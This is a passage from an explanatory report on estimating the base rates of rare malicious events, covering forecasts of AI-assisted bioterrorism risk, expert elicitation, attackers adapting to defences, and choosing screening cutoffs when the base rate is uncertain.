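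Since then, interest has turned to whether artificial intelligence could help people make biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports estimates by 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters of the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded against misuse and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

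Most participants thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken at face value, the panel's answers then implied a risk of 1.5%, five times the baseline of 0.3%. Some months later, the institute asked a new group of 77 forecasters about a very similar event, and their median was again 0.3%. The groups were different, so the forecasters did not necessarily contradict themselves, but a policymaker who had planned around the first panel's conditional forecast would have used a number five times the second group's median.

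Parry, Williams and colleagues describe this second survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The 77 respondents were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. A quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, so the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200. Because the event included accidents such as laboratory leaks, each estimate is an upper limit on the same forecaster's estimate for a deliberate attack. Someone who expects nine in ten such outbreaks to begin with an accident would put the risk of a deliberate one at a tenth of their stated figure.

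The forecasters also predicted the result of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with AI to complete all three tasks. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

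Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning this. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates were much closer together than before. But the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so some may have moved towards the group.

It makes sense that the experiment changed so little, because it measured whether beginners can do the laboratory work, and the risk also depends on how many people want to cause an epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) treats ability and intent separately. Its model covers only attacks by individuals or very small groups. It multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would not be caught or stopped, the share who would try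 in a given year, and the chance that the virus then spreads into an epidemic. The model then uses an estimate of deaths to convert this probability into an expected death toll.

The result is 0.15% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. Righetti then supposes that AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps with planning the attack. The estimate rises to 1.0%, with an interval from 0.15% to 13%.

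The base rate in this model is the share of people who would try an attack. Righetti puts it at about three in ten million a year for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, three in a hundred million for science graduates and one in a hundred million for everyone else. Researchers can repeat the trial with newer models to learn more about skill, but no experiment can measure these shares. Righetti's 0.15% is also hard to reconcile with the surveys' 0.3%. If both were right, lone attackers would account for roughly half of the danger, and states, organised groups and laboratory accidents combined for the other half.

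### Getting better answers from experts

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reviewed the evidence on expert judgement of major accidents. They suggest three advantages that an expert might have over other people: private information, an understanding of causes, and general skill at forecasting. Private information and general skill help when past data are a guide to the future, while an understanding of causes helps in new situations, if anybody has one. All three are weakest when there are few data and the causes are obscure, as is usual with rare malicious events.

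In forecasts of Active Site's trial, the virologists knew most about the laboratory work but were the furthest off. Their median forecasts were 30% for the internet-only group and 40% for the group with AI. The superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. Parry and Williams's team warn that the groups were small and the differences noisy.

Some methods of questioning experts, known as elicitation, try to find out whose judgement to trust. Researchers ask each expert for a best guess and a range, for instance one that should contain the truth 90% of the time. An expert whose ranges do contain the truth 90% of the time is well calibrated. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical method", researchers first ask seed questions, to which they know the answers and the experts do not. They then give more weight to the experts who did well on these when they combine the answers to the real question.

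Researchers still dispute how much the seed questions reveal. According to Rae and Alexander, Bolger and Rowe think the questions mainly test skill at expressing uncertainty, so a well-calibrated person who knows little about the subject may get more weight than a specialist. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and he sees no reason why it should not carry over to the real question.

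The forecasts about Active Site's trial allow a rough check. Parry and colleagues ranked the forecasters by their accuracy on 12 questions with known answers, much as Cooke would with seed questions. In the first survey, the median estimate of the risk of an outbreak was 0.18% among the 15 most accurate forecasters and 0.3% among all of them. The middle half of the top 15's estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of about 70, so listening only to them would have left most of the disagreement in place.

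The way a researcher asks can also shift the answers. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. This effect is called anchoring, and a number from a respected colleague is likely to be a stronger anchor than a wheel. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's report and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6% against Righetti's 0.15% and 1.0%. Their agreement is weaker evidence because they had already seen Righetti's numbers. Delphi panels carry the same risk, because people who learn from one another's estimates can also anchor on them.

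Someone then has to combine the estimates. Rae and Alexander found no evidence that complicated methods of doing this beat simple ones. But when estimates span many powers of ten, simple methods can give very different results. The ordinary average of Allison's 6.9% a year and Mueller's one in 5.8 billion is about 3.4%, almost exactly Bunn's figure, because Mueller's number is too small to affect it. The geometric mean, found by multiplying the two and taking the square root, is about one in 290,000. Both estimates affect it equally, and it is some 10,000 times lower than the ordinary average.

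### Nothing to score them against

Unlike weather forecasters, who find out every day whether it rained, people who forecast rare attacks may never find out whether they were right. Rae and Alexander cite a review of eight studies that compared experts' judgements of risk with other people's, and none of the eight indicated how accurate the judgements were.

Allison lost the bets in 2014 but stood by the forecast, comparing it to a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, for which a single tails is very little evidence. Allison then gave the same odds of 51% or more for an attack before the end of 2024, and none happened. A decade without an attack is about twice as likely if Mueller is right as if Allison is, since Allison gave it a 49% chance and Mueller practically 100%. By Bayes' rule, two such decades multiply the odds in favor of Mueller's view by about 4, which is enough to shift someone's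 opinion but far from decisive. Multiplying the odds by 20 would take about 42 years without an attack, so Allison was nearly right that refuting the forecast would take a lifetime.

The estimates for epidemics are even harder to test. In the second survey, the middle half of forecasters ranged from 0.005% to 1% a year. It would take about 300 years without an outbreak to produce a ratio of 20 in favour of the lower figure. A single outbreak would produce a ratio of 200 in favour of the higher one, though people might still argue about whether anyone had caused it, as they have over the origin of COVID-19.

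Loose wording can make even a short-term forecast impossible to score. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* (D'Agostino and Martin, 2009) reports that in December 2008 a US commission judged it more likely than not that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013. In April 2013 somebody posted letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator. Whether the forecast came true depends on whether a few poisoned letters count as the use of a weapon of mass destruction.

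### Whether to use the numbers at all

Downes and Hobbs conclude that numerical estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism are misleading. They borrow a classification from the risk researcher John Adams, who distinguishes dangers that people perceive directly, dangers that only science reveals, such as cholera in drinking water, and "virtual" risks, for which nobody has enough data to give a meaningful probability. Their example of a virtual risk is an invasion by hostile aliens, because astronomers could list every habitable planet in the galaxy and still know nothing about the inhabitants' intentions. They argue that nuclear terrorism is also a virtual risk. They would still use models like Bunn's, but to find out which steps experts disagree about and why.

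The cryptographer Martin Hellman, writing about nuclear war and not terrorism, argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that an estimate good to only one or two powers of ten can settle a policy question. If nuclear deterrence had a one in 100 million chance of failing each year, society could accept the risk. At 1% a year, a child born today would have a worse than even chance of getting through an 85-year life without a nuclear war. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), Hellman starts with a rate that is plainly too high, such as 1% a day, and one that is plainly too low, such as one in a million a year. He then moves each limit inwards by a factor of ten at a time until neither is easy to rule out. He arrives at about 1% a year. The National Academies' committee thought the approach worth investigating, but noted that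 it had not been widely tested.

Whether a rough estimate is good enough depends on where the action threshold lies. Suppose a security programme costs $1 billion a year and would halve the risk of nuclear terrorism. If an attack would cost $4 trillion, the programme is worth its price when the risk is above 0.05% a year. Bunn's estimates of 3.4% and 0.8% are both well above that, and so is the 0.1% a year implied by analysts who expect a 1% chance per decade. Anyone who is confident that the risk is between 0.1% and 10% a year can therefore approve the programme without choosing a number, as Hellman says. Allison similarly argues that it hardly matters whether the odds for a decade are 51% or 15%. The estimate does matter if the risk might be as low as Mueller's figure, which is below the threshold.

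The dispute is mostly about the lower limit, and Hellman has better evidence on this for nuclear war than anyone has for terrorism. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Near misses like that make a rate of one in a million a year hard to believe. For nuclear terrorism, the closest equivalents in Bunn's article are 18 confirmed seizures of stolen bomb material, none known to have involved a terrorist buyer, so they are weaker evidence against a very low rate.

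An agency that declines to estimate the risk still implies an estimate through its decisions, just as it does when it picks a score cutoff. If it pays for the $1 billion programme, it is acting as if the risk were above 0.05% a year. Downes and Hobbs also object to event trees for a reason that would apply even if all the experts agreed. An event tree gives each step a fixed probability, which suits a reactor's pumps but not terrorists, because they react to new defences.

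## Attackers who respond to the defender's estimate

A government uses its estimate of where terrorists will strike to help decide where to post guards, and terrorists can see the guards. The probability of an attack therefore depends on the defences, on what attackers find out about them, and sometimes on the estimate itself.

### Estimates that defeat or fulfil themselves

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example in which a government's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker assumes that the government has prepared for the top two and that the bottom two are too unlikely to work, and so chooses the middle one. The attacks that the experts thought most likely then have no chance of happening. If the experts respond by moving the middle attack to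 the top, the attacker switches to a different one.

Now suppose that the attacker has little idea which attack would work, trusts the government's experts to know, and tries whichever attack they rank as most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then correctly predict the attacker's choice, even if the experts had made it at random. The experts and their evidence may be the same in both examples. Only the attacker's rule for choosing differs, and the defender may not know that rule.

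The chance that an attack succeeds depends on the attacker's rule for when to attack, not only on technical factors. An attacker who waits until success is nearly certain will attack rarely and seldom fail, while an impatient one will attack sooner and fail more often. Nobody can predict the success rate without knowing how patient the attacker is.

Both ranking examples assume that attackers know the ranking, which governments can keep secret. But governments can't hide every guard and scanner, and where they place them reveals much of the ranking.

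### Two plans of attack

Brown and Cox's main example works even if the attacker never sees the estimate. An attacker has the resources for only one of two plans, and both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can guard one target heavily, which limits deaths there to 100,000, or guard both lightly, which limits deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about succeeding.

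Given these facts, the attacker chooses B, so the defender should guard B. That saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, compared with 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000 from guarding both targets.

But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker goes ahead. Otherwise the attacker turns to A, which succeeds three times in ten. Guarding B still saves 540,000 lives, because it does nothing for target A. Guarding both now saves more:

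0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The defender's figures of 30% and 60% were correct. But the defender wrongly predicted the attacker's choice from what the defender knew, even though the attacker would know more by the time of the attack.

If the attacker can research both plans and prefers A when both would work, the chance of an attack on A is 30% and the chance of an attack on B is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. In the remaining 28% of cases, neither plan would work and the attacker does nothing.

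| What the attacker can research | Chance of attack on A | Chance of attack on B | Expected deaths, guarding B | Expected deaths, guarding both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Plan B | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

All three rows fit what the defender knows. More data on the targets would not show which row is right, because that depends on what the attacker can find out. Brown and Cox call such a collection of possible probabilities an uncertainty set. They recommend the defence whose worst result across the set is least bad, which here means guarding both targets.

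They also conclude, without support from their numbers, that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because only then might there be no attack. The chance of an attack does fall from 100% to 72%. But an attacker with that much information never fails, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%. Even with the best defence in each case, expected deaths rise from 60,000 to 144,000.

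Records of past attacks can mislead a defender in a similar way. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, the defender knows only the totals in the bottom row of this table, while the attackers also know who carried out each attack:

| Successful attacks | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
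| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type 1 looks about four times as dangerous in the totals only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. Type 2 is the easier attack for both groups. If the defender strengthens the defences against type 1 and everyone switches to type 2, the overall success rate rises from 29% to about 49%. The example doesn't explain why elite attackers chose the attack that worked less often. They may have found type 2 too expensive, in which case they might give up when the defender blocks type 1. The defender would also need to know whether they would switch or give up.

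### Substitution

US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. Until then, hijackers had seized more than 16 aircraft a quarter worldwide. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to estimate how much the number of attacks of each kind changed when screening began. In their model, the number of attacks of each kind depended on the recent numbers of every kind.

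Hijackings fell, but terrorists turned to other attacks. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, reports 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents that did not involve aircraft, and seven more assassinations. Threats and incidents involving diplomats also became less common, so the total number of attacks did not necessarily rise. An analyst who counted only hijackings would have seen the rate fall sharply, while one who counted all hostage-taking would have seen it fall by only about two incidents a quarter.

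After the United States fortified its embassies in October 1976, attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but terrorists assassinated more diplomats and soldiers who had left the protected compounds.

Metal detectors probably don't account for the whole fall in hijackings, because in February 1973 the United States and Cuba, a common destination for hijackers, also agreed to return or prosecute them. A systematic review published by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counter-terrorism measure. The reviewers accepted that metal detectors reduce hijackings, but said only that attackers may have shifted to other kinds of attack.

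Attackers can also change when they attack. After the American raid on Libya in 1986, terrorists attacked American and British interests more often, but attacks returned to their earlier level within months. Sandler attributes this to terrorists carrying out planned attacks early and then having to replace what they had used up. An official who measured the rate during the lull after such a burst might conclude that the raid had worked. Clauset (2010) found that Palestinian groups' choices in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict depended partly on the countermeasures they expected, and that such relationships often changed over time.

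### A base rate that depends on the screening

Some would-be attackers give up altogether. Economists usually explain this by saying, as *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) does, that defences either raise the cost of an attack or lower its chance of success. Let G be what a would-be attacker hopes to gain from a success, F what capture would cost, and s the sensitivity of the test at the door. Trying is worthwhile only if

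(1 − s) × G > s × F

which means that s must be below G/(G + F). The formula has the same shape as the defender's action threshold. People with as much to lose as to gain give up once the sensitivity passes 50%. Those who value success nine times as much as they fear capture give up at 90%. For somebody who is ready to die, F may be close to zero, and then no realistic test is a deterrent. Sandler offers this as one reason why tougher American laws against terrorism, passed in 1984, had no measurable effect.

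The base rate at the door is therefore the share of people for whom G/(G + F) is higher than the sensitivity they believe the test has. It falls if people come to believe the test has improved, whether or not it has.

Consider again the test on a million people, ten of them malicious, that caught nine and wrongly flagged about 10,000. Suppose 100 malicious people would have come without the test, and it scared off 90 of them. An official who counts only the people caught will conclude the test stops one malicious person for every 1,100 false alarms. With the 90 who stayed away included, the test stopped 99, or one for every 100 false alarms. If the official abolishes the test because it catches so few people, the base rate will rise tenfold.

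Both base rates are correct, but they apply to different decisions. Staff deciding what to do about a flagged person should use one in 100,000, the rate among people who turn up. An official deciding whether to test at all needs to know how many attackers would turn up without the test, and the only direct way to find out is to stop testing. The official also needs to know where the 90 went, because if they attacked a railway station instead, the test did much less to protect the country than to protect the building.

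### The dispute over the American bioterrorism assessment

In 2004 a presidential directive required regular assessments of the threat to the United States from biological weapons. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed the first in 2006, using an event tree to rank 28 biological agents by risk. Experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, including the terrorists' choices of agent and target, and computer models estimated the casualties.

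DHS asked the National Research Council to review the method, and in 2008 the Council's committee objected to using experts' guesses for the terrorists' decisions. It wrote that the probability of an adversary choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input", and that analysts should work it out from the terrorists' goals and the defences they can observe. The committee also reported mathematical mistakes, and advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

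Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), five of the committee's members, explain the objection in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* by analogy with the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argue that experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as a target and aircraft as weapons, and that multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the attacks look like an insignificant risk.

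The analogy proves less than they suggest, because an event tree allows for the improbability of any particular plot by adding up all the plots. The total is wrong only if attackers tend to choose the deadlier plots and the experts have not allowed for it. Suppose there are ten possible targets, and an attack would kill 3,000 people at one and 30 at each of the others. Experts who think all ten equally likely will expect 327 deaths from an attack. But an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible and knows which target is deadliest will choose that one, so the right figure is 3,000.

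In its rebuttal, DHS (2008) doubted that terrorists know so much, since even the government, after a decade of work on its models, could not always predict the casualties from a biological attack. It said that a model of the terrorists' choices would need data on the consequences they expect, which nobody has. DHS added that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered how terrorists decide, and that a simpler method, run in parallel, had confirmed 75 to 80% of the rankings.

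Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, argue for the method. They accept that terrorists adapt, so they propose estimating the probability of each attack given present defences and intelligence, and estimating it again when the defences change. They argue that every probability depends on what the estimator knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorists and earthquakes. They would show decision makers the new estimate beside the old one, because it is nearly impossible to tell how much terrorists know about a new defence.

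They also argue that numbers are clearer than words. In 1951 American intelligence officials called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, meant odds of 65:35 in favour, but the State Department had understood much lower odds. When Kent asked his co-authors what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

Brown and Cox wrote their article, including the example of the two plans, to refute the claim that there was no fundamental difference. Ezell objected in a letter that analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have. The debate was among insiders, since Brown had sat on the Council's committee and Bennett had managed the DHS assessment.

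Ezell and colleagues are right that a defender can put a probability on something that only the attacker knows. In the example of the two plans, a defender who sees an even chance that the attacker can research plan B should put the chance of an attack on A at 20%. Guarding B is then still the better choice, and guarding both becomes better once the chance that the attacker can do the research passes 62.5%. But a defender who asks experts only how likely each attack is will not learn that the decision depends on the attacker's ability to do the research. Brown and Cox object that the standard method leaves out the attacker's information, though they do not say that modelling it is impossible.

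### Modelling the attacker's choice

In 2009, David Banks, another member of the Council's committee, joined David Ríos Insua and Jesús Ríos in proposing a way to include it, which they called adversarial risk analysis. The usual tool for studying opponents is game theory, which looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own. Finding one normally requires each side to know the other's goals and beliefs. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes that assumption as frequently unrealistic. Adversarial risk analysis drops this assumption and solves the problem for only one side, here the defender.

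The defender first writes down the decision as the attacker would see it, with the options, the chance that each succeeds and the value of each outcome. Since the defender doesn't know the attacker's values, each gets a probability distribution instead of a single number. A computer draws one set of values at random, works out the best option for an attacker with those values, and repeats this thousands of times. If plan A is best in 300 of every 1,000 draws, the defender puts its probability at 30%. The defender does the same for every possible defence and picks the one with the best expected result.

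The probability of an attack is now an output, as the Council wanted, and it changes with the defence. The method also answers DHS's objection that terrorists may misjudge the consequences, because the defender can include these misjudgements in the distributions. *Insider threat modeling* (2019), a paper on employees who betray their employers, presents the method as an answer to criticisms like Brown and Cox's.

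But the defender still has to supply the distributions. In the example of the two plans, suppose that the attacker can do no research. An attacker who cares only about succeeding picks B, so guarding B leaves 60,000 expected deaths and guarding both targets leaves 120,000. An attacker who wants as many deaths as possible, and can see the defences, will switch to A if B is heavily guarded, and expected deaths rise to 300,000. Guarding both keeps them at 120,000. So the defender should guard both if there is more than a 25% chance that the attacker is trying to maximise deaths. Two analysts who put that chance at 10% and 50% will recommend different defences, as they might if they disagreed about the chance of each attack.

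The defender must assume more than the attacker's goals. The overview also lists uncertainty about how the opponent reasons, which is where the attacker who avoided the experts' favourites differed from the one who followed them. According to *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021), the defender must also assume a mathematical form for the attacker's preferences. The attacker's choice may also depend on what the attacker expects the defender to do, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on indefinitely.

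Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, suggest stopping this chain where the information runs out and using a non-informative prior there, one that is supposed to favour no particular answer. Laplace's and Jeffreys's priors are both non-informative, yet their estimates after 50 years without an event differed by a factor of two.

The exchange can still be worthwhile because analysts may know more about a group's goals than about how often it will attack. Many groups publish their aims and have a history of choosing certain targets. A judgement about goals also applies to every target at once, and the calculation shows which assumptions the decision depends on. A defender choosing between the two plans does not need an exact probability if they are confident that the attacker is probably trying to kill as many people as possible.

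The method helps much less with estimating the base rate in screening. Naveiro and colleagues use it to sort malicious items from innocent ones when attackers disguise the malicious ones. For example, fraudsters who learn that banks look closely at large payments start to make small ones. Suppose that 90% of fraudulent payments would be large if fraudsters took no precautions, against 10% of honest ones. A small payment then has a likelihood ratio for fraud of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. If the bank expects fraudsters to disguise half of their large payments as small ones, 55% of fraudulent payments will be small and the ratio rises to about 0.61. For a large payment, the ratio falls from 9 to 4.5, so payment size becomes weaker evidence either way.

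These corrections all apply to Λ. The share of items that are malicious, π, remains an input, which Naveiro and colleagues estimate from past data that they assume nobody has manipulated. A bank can collect fraud data that come close to meeting this assumption, but an agency looking for spies cannot, and it cannot infer how many spies there are from a good model of how a spy would behave.

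## How uncertainty in the base rate moves a screening decision

An agency that doesn't know how many spies there are must still decide whom to investigate. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the evidence with a rough estimate of the base rate π, and any error in that estimate carries into the calculated probability that a person is a spy.

### How an error in π carries through

When malice is rare, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so the probability of malice after the evidence is roughly π × Λ. If the estimate of π is ten times too high, so is that probability. The table shows the test on a million people, in which a flag had a Λ of 90, applied to groups with other base rates.

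| Base rate | Probability of malice after a flag |
|---|---|
| one in a billion | one in 11 million |
| one in 10 million | one in 111,000 |
| one in 100,000 | one in 1,112 |
| one in 1,000 | one in 12 |
| one in 10 | 91% |

Each base rate is a hundred times the one above it. Up to one in 1,000, the probability after a flag also rises about a hundredfold at each step. The last step raises it only elevenfold, because a probability cannot exceed 1. In general, if the probability after the evidence is p, a 1% error in the prior odds causes an error of (1 − p)% in p. That error is almost 1% when p is tiny and 0.5% when p is 0.5.

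Doctors often work with base rates like those at the bottom of the table, where uncertainty in the base rate has less effect on the chance that a positive result is correct. Ben-Haim and Dacso (2024), in *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence*, mention that the incidence of COVID-19 could be anywhere from 1.7% to 61.8%, a factor of 36. If a test is right about 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy ones, the chance that somebody who tests positive is ill would then run from 13% to 94%, a factor of seven. Spies and poisoners are so rare that a 36-fold uncertainty in their base rate would make the corresponding chance uncertain by about the same factor.

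Suppose two officials use the same test, but one believes π is one in 100,000 and the other believes it is one in a billion. Their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 before the test, and by the same factor after it if they see the same result. The first official will give someone who passed the test a probability of being malicious about 11 times as high as the second official will give someone who failed it.

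Only evidence that is stronger by the same factor can make up for a lower base rate. If the base rate π is a hundred times lower than the agency thought, a flag's likelihood ratio Λ must rise from 90 to 9,000 to leave the same probability of malice. Better sensitivity would barely raise Λ, so the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.01%.

A second test may be easier to arrange. Matthews (2025), in *A statistical fallacy of seismic importance*, points out that the likelihood ratios of successive tests multiply, so evidence accumulates quickly. Two flags with a Λ of 90 each have a combined Λ of 8,100 if the tests' errors are independent. But an innocent person may fail both tests for the same reason, such as sharing a name with a suspect. If 10% of the innocent people who fail the first test also fail the second, instead of 1%, the second flag has a Λ of only 9 and the combined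 Λ is 810.

Errors in Λ affect the decision in the same way as errors in π, though they are usually smaller. Sensitivity estimates from studies of CT scans for lung cancer differed by a factor of three, while the base rate of a rare attack can easily be uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency screens people who apply to enter a sensitive site. Investigating an innocent applicant costs C = $1,000, and investigating a malicious one averts a loss of B = $100 million. The agency should investigate anyone whose chance of being malicious is above the action threshold p* = C/(C + B), which is about one in 100,000. It knows only that the base rate π lies between one in a billion (10⁻⁹) and one in 100,000 (10⁻⁵).

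Each applicant receives a score. Innocent applicants' scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them score between −1 and 1. Malicious applicants' scores follow the same curve moved up to an average of 3. The likelihood ratio of a score x is the height of the malicious curve at x divided by the height of the innocent one:

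Λ = e^(−(x−3)²/2) / e^(−x²/2) = e^(3x − 4.5)

A score of 1.5, halfway between the two averages, has a Λ of 1 and is no evidence either way. Since π is tiny, π/(1 − π) is practically π, and the rule for acting becomes

π × e^(3x − 4.5) > C/B

Dividing by π and taking logarithms gives 3x − 4.5 > ln(C/(πB)), so the agency should investigate everyone who scores above

x = 1.5 + ln(C/(πB))/3

| π | Cutoff x | Malicious applicants caught | Innocent applicants flagged, per million |
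|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.57 | 6% | 2.4 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3.80 | 21% | 72 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3.04 | 49% | 1,200 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.27 | 77% | 11,700 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.50 | 93% | 66,800 |

Each row gives the best policy for an official who believes its value of π. The scores, costs and applicants are the same in every row, but one official would investigate two or three innocent people in a million and another 66,800. Each tenfold fall in π raises the cutoff by ln(10)/3, or about 0.77 points.

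Officials who agree on the range of π but not on its value will still agree that anyone who scores above 4.57 should be investigated and that nobody who scores below 1.5 should be. They can disagree only about applicants with scores in between, who make up about 7% of the innocent applicants and 87% of the malicious ones. So for most malicious applicants, the estimate of π determines whether the agency investigates them.

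The example assumes a more accurate test than most real ones. Scurich and colleagues use the same pair of curves to model the selection of airline passengers for quicker screening, and they list the distance between the two averages for real tests, in standard deviations. For most tests in common use, the distance is between 1 and 2. Published values for the polygraph run from 1.5 to 2.7, eyewitnesses identifying faces reach 0.8, and values of 3 or more are rare.

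With weaker evidence, π matters even more. If the two averages were 2 points apart instead of 3, the best cutoff at π = 10⁻⁵ would catch 84% of malicious applicants, but the best cutoff at 10⁻⁹ would catch only about one in 6,400. An official who believed the lower estimate would do almost as well without the test.

### What a wrong estimate costs

The expected cost per applicant has two parts. The cost of investigating innocent people is the false positive rate times $1,000. The cost of missing malicious applicants is π times the share of them that the agency misses times $100 million. The next table uses the two extreme cutoffs.

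| True π | Cutoff 4.57, for someone who believes 10⁻⁹ | Cutoff 1.50, for someone who believes 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | $0.10 | $67 |
| 10⁻⁵ | $942 | $134 |

If the agency assumes a base rate of 10⁻⁹ and the true rate is 10⁻⁵, it loses $942 per applicant, of which $134 was unavoidable. If it assumes 10⁻⁵ and the true rate is 10⁻⁹, it spends $67 per applicant when ten cents would have been enough. For a million applicants, the avoidable loss is about $808 million in the first case and $67 million in the second, so with these stakes underestimating the base rate wastes about 12 times as much as overestimating it.

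At a base rate of 10⁻⁹, the best screening policy is hardly worth using, because the expected loss without screening is about ten cents per applicant and the test saves only a third of a cent. At 10⁻⁵, the expected loss without screening is $1,000 per applicant, and the test saves $866.

Varshney and Varshney (2008), in *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing*, prove that acting on a wrong base rate always raises the expected loss. They studied decision makers who can keep only a few base rates in mind, such as a football referee who sorts players into a few levels of dirtiness and judges each tackle accordingly. For any fixed cutoff, the expected loss is a straight-line function of the true base rate π. The lowest achievable expected loss is a curve that touches each of these lines only where the true π equals the π assumed in choosing the cutoff, and lies below the line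 everywhere else.

Because the line is tangent to the curve at that point, small errors in the assumed π add very little cost. If the true π is 10⁻⁵, assuming half that value adds $10 to the cost per applicant, and assuming a tenth of it adds $110. An agency that knows π to within a factor of two could proceed without a better estimate, but hardly any agency in this field knows it that precisely.

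The lines for the cutoffs of 4.57 and 1.50 also cross. Both cutoffs cost about $72 per applicant when π is about one in 1.3 million, so an official choosing between just these two would only need to know whether π is above or below that number.

Scurich and colleagues conclude that choosing the right cutoff matters more when the score is more accurate. This is true of errors measured in points on the scale, because each point is stronger evidence on a better test. But errors in π can matter more when the test is weaker. If the true π is 10⁻⁵ and the estimate is ten times too low, the error wastes $110 per applicant when the averages are 3 points apart and $259 when they are 2 points apart, because the same error moves the weaker test's cutoff further.

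### The break-even base rate

The crossing point is an example of a break-even base rate, the value of π at which two actions are equally good. For the simple choice between acting on a piece of evidence and ignoring it, the threshold rule gives

π/(1 − π) = C/(B × Λ)

If the yes/no test with a Λ of 90 replaces the scores and the stakes stay the same, acting on a flag breaks even at a base rate π of 0.00001/90, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ (one in nine million). Following up every flag costs about $10 per applicant screened, because 1% of innocent people fail the test. It averts an expected loss of 0.9 × π × $100 million per applicant, which is $900 if π is 10⁻⁵ and nine cents if π is 10⁻⁹.

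The agency gains $890 per applicant at one end of its range for π and loses $9.91 at the other. The break-even value is almost exactly two powers of ten from either end, so what the agency should do after a flag depends on its estimate of π.

Calculating the break-even value first is still useful, because the agency then only has to judge whether π is above or below one in nine million, and sometimes it has enough evidence to do that.

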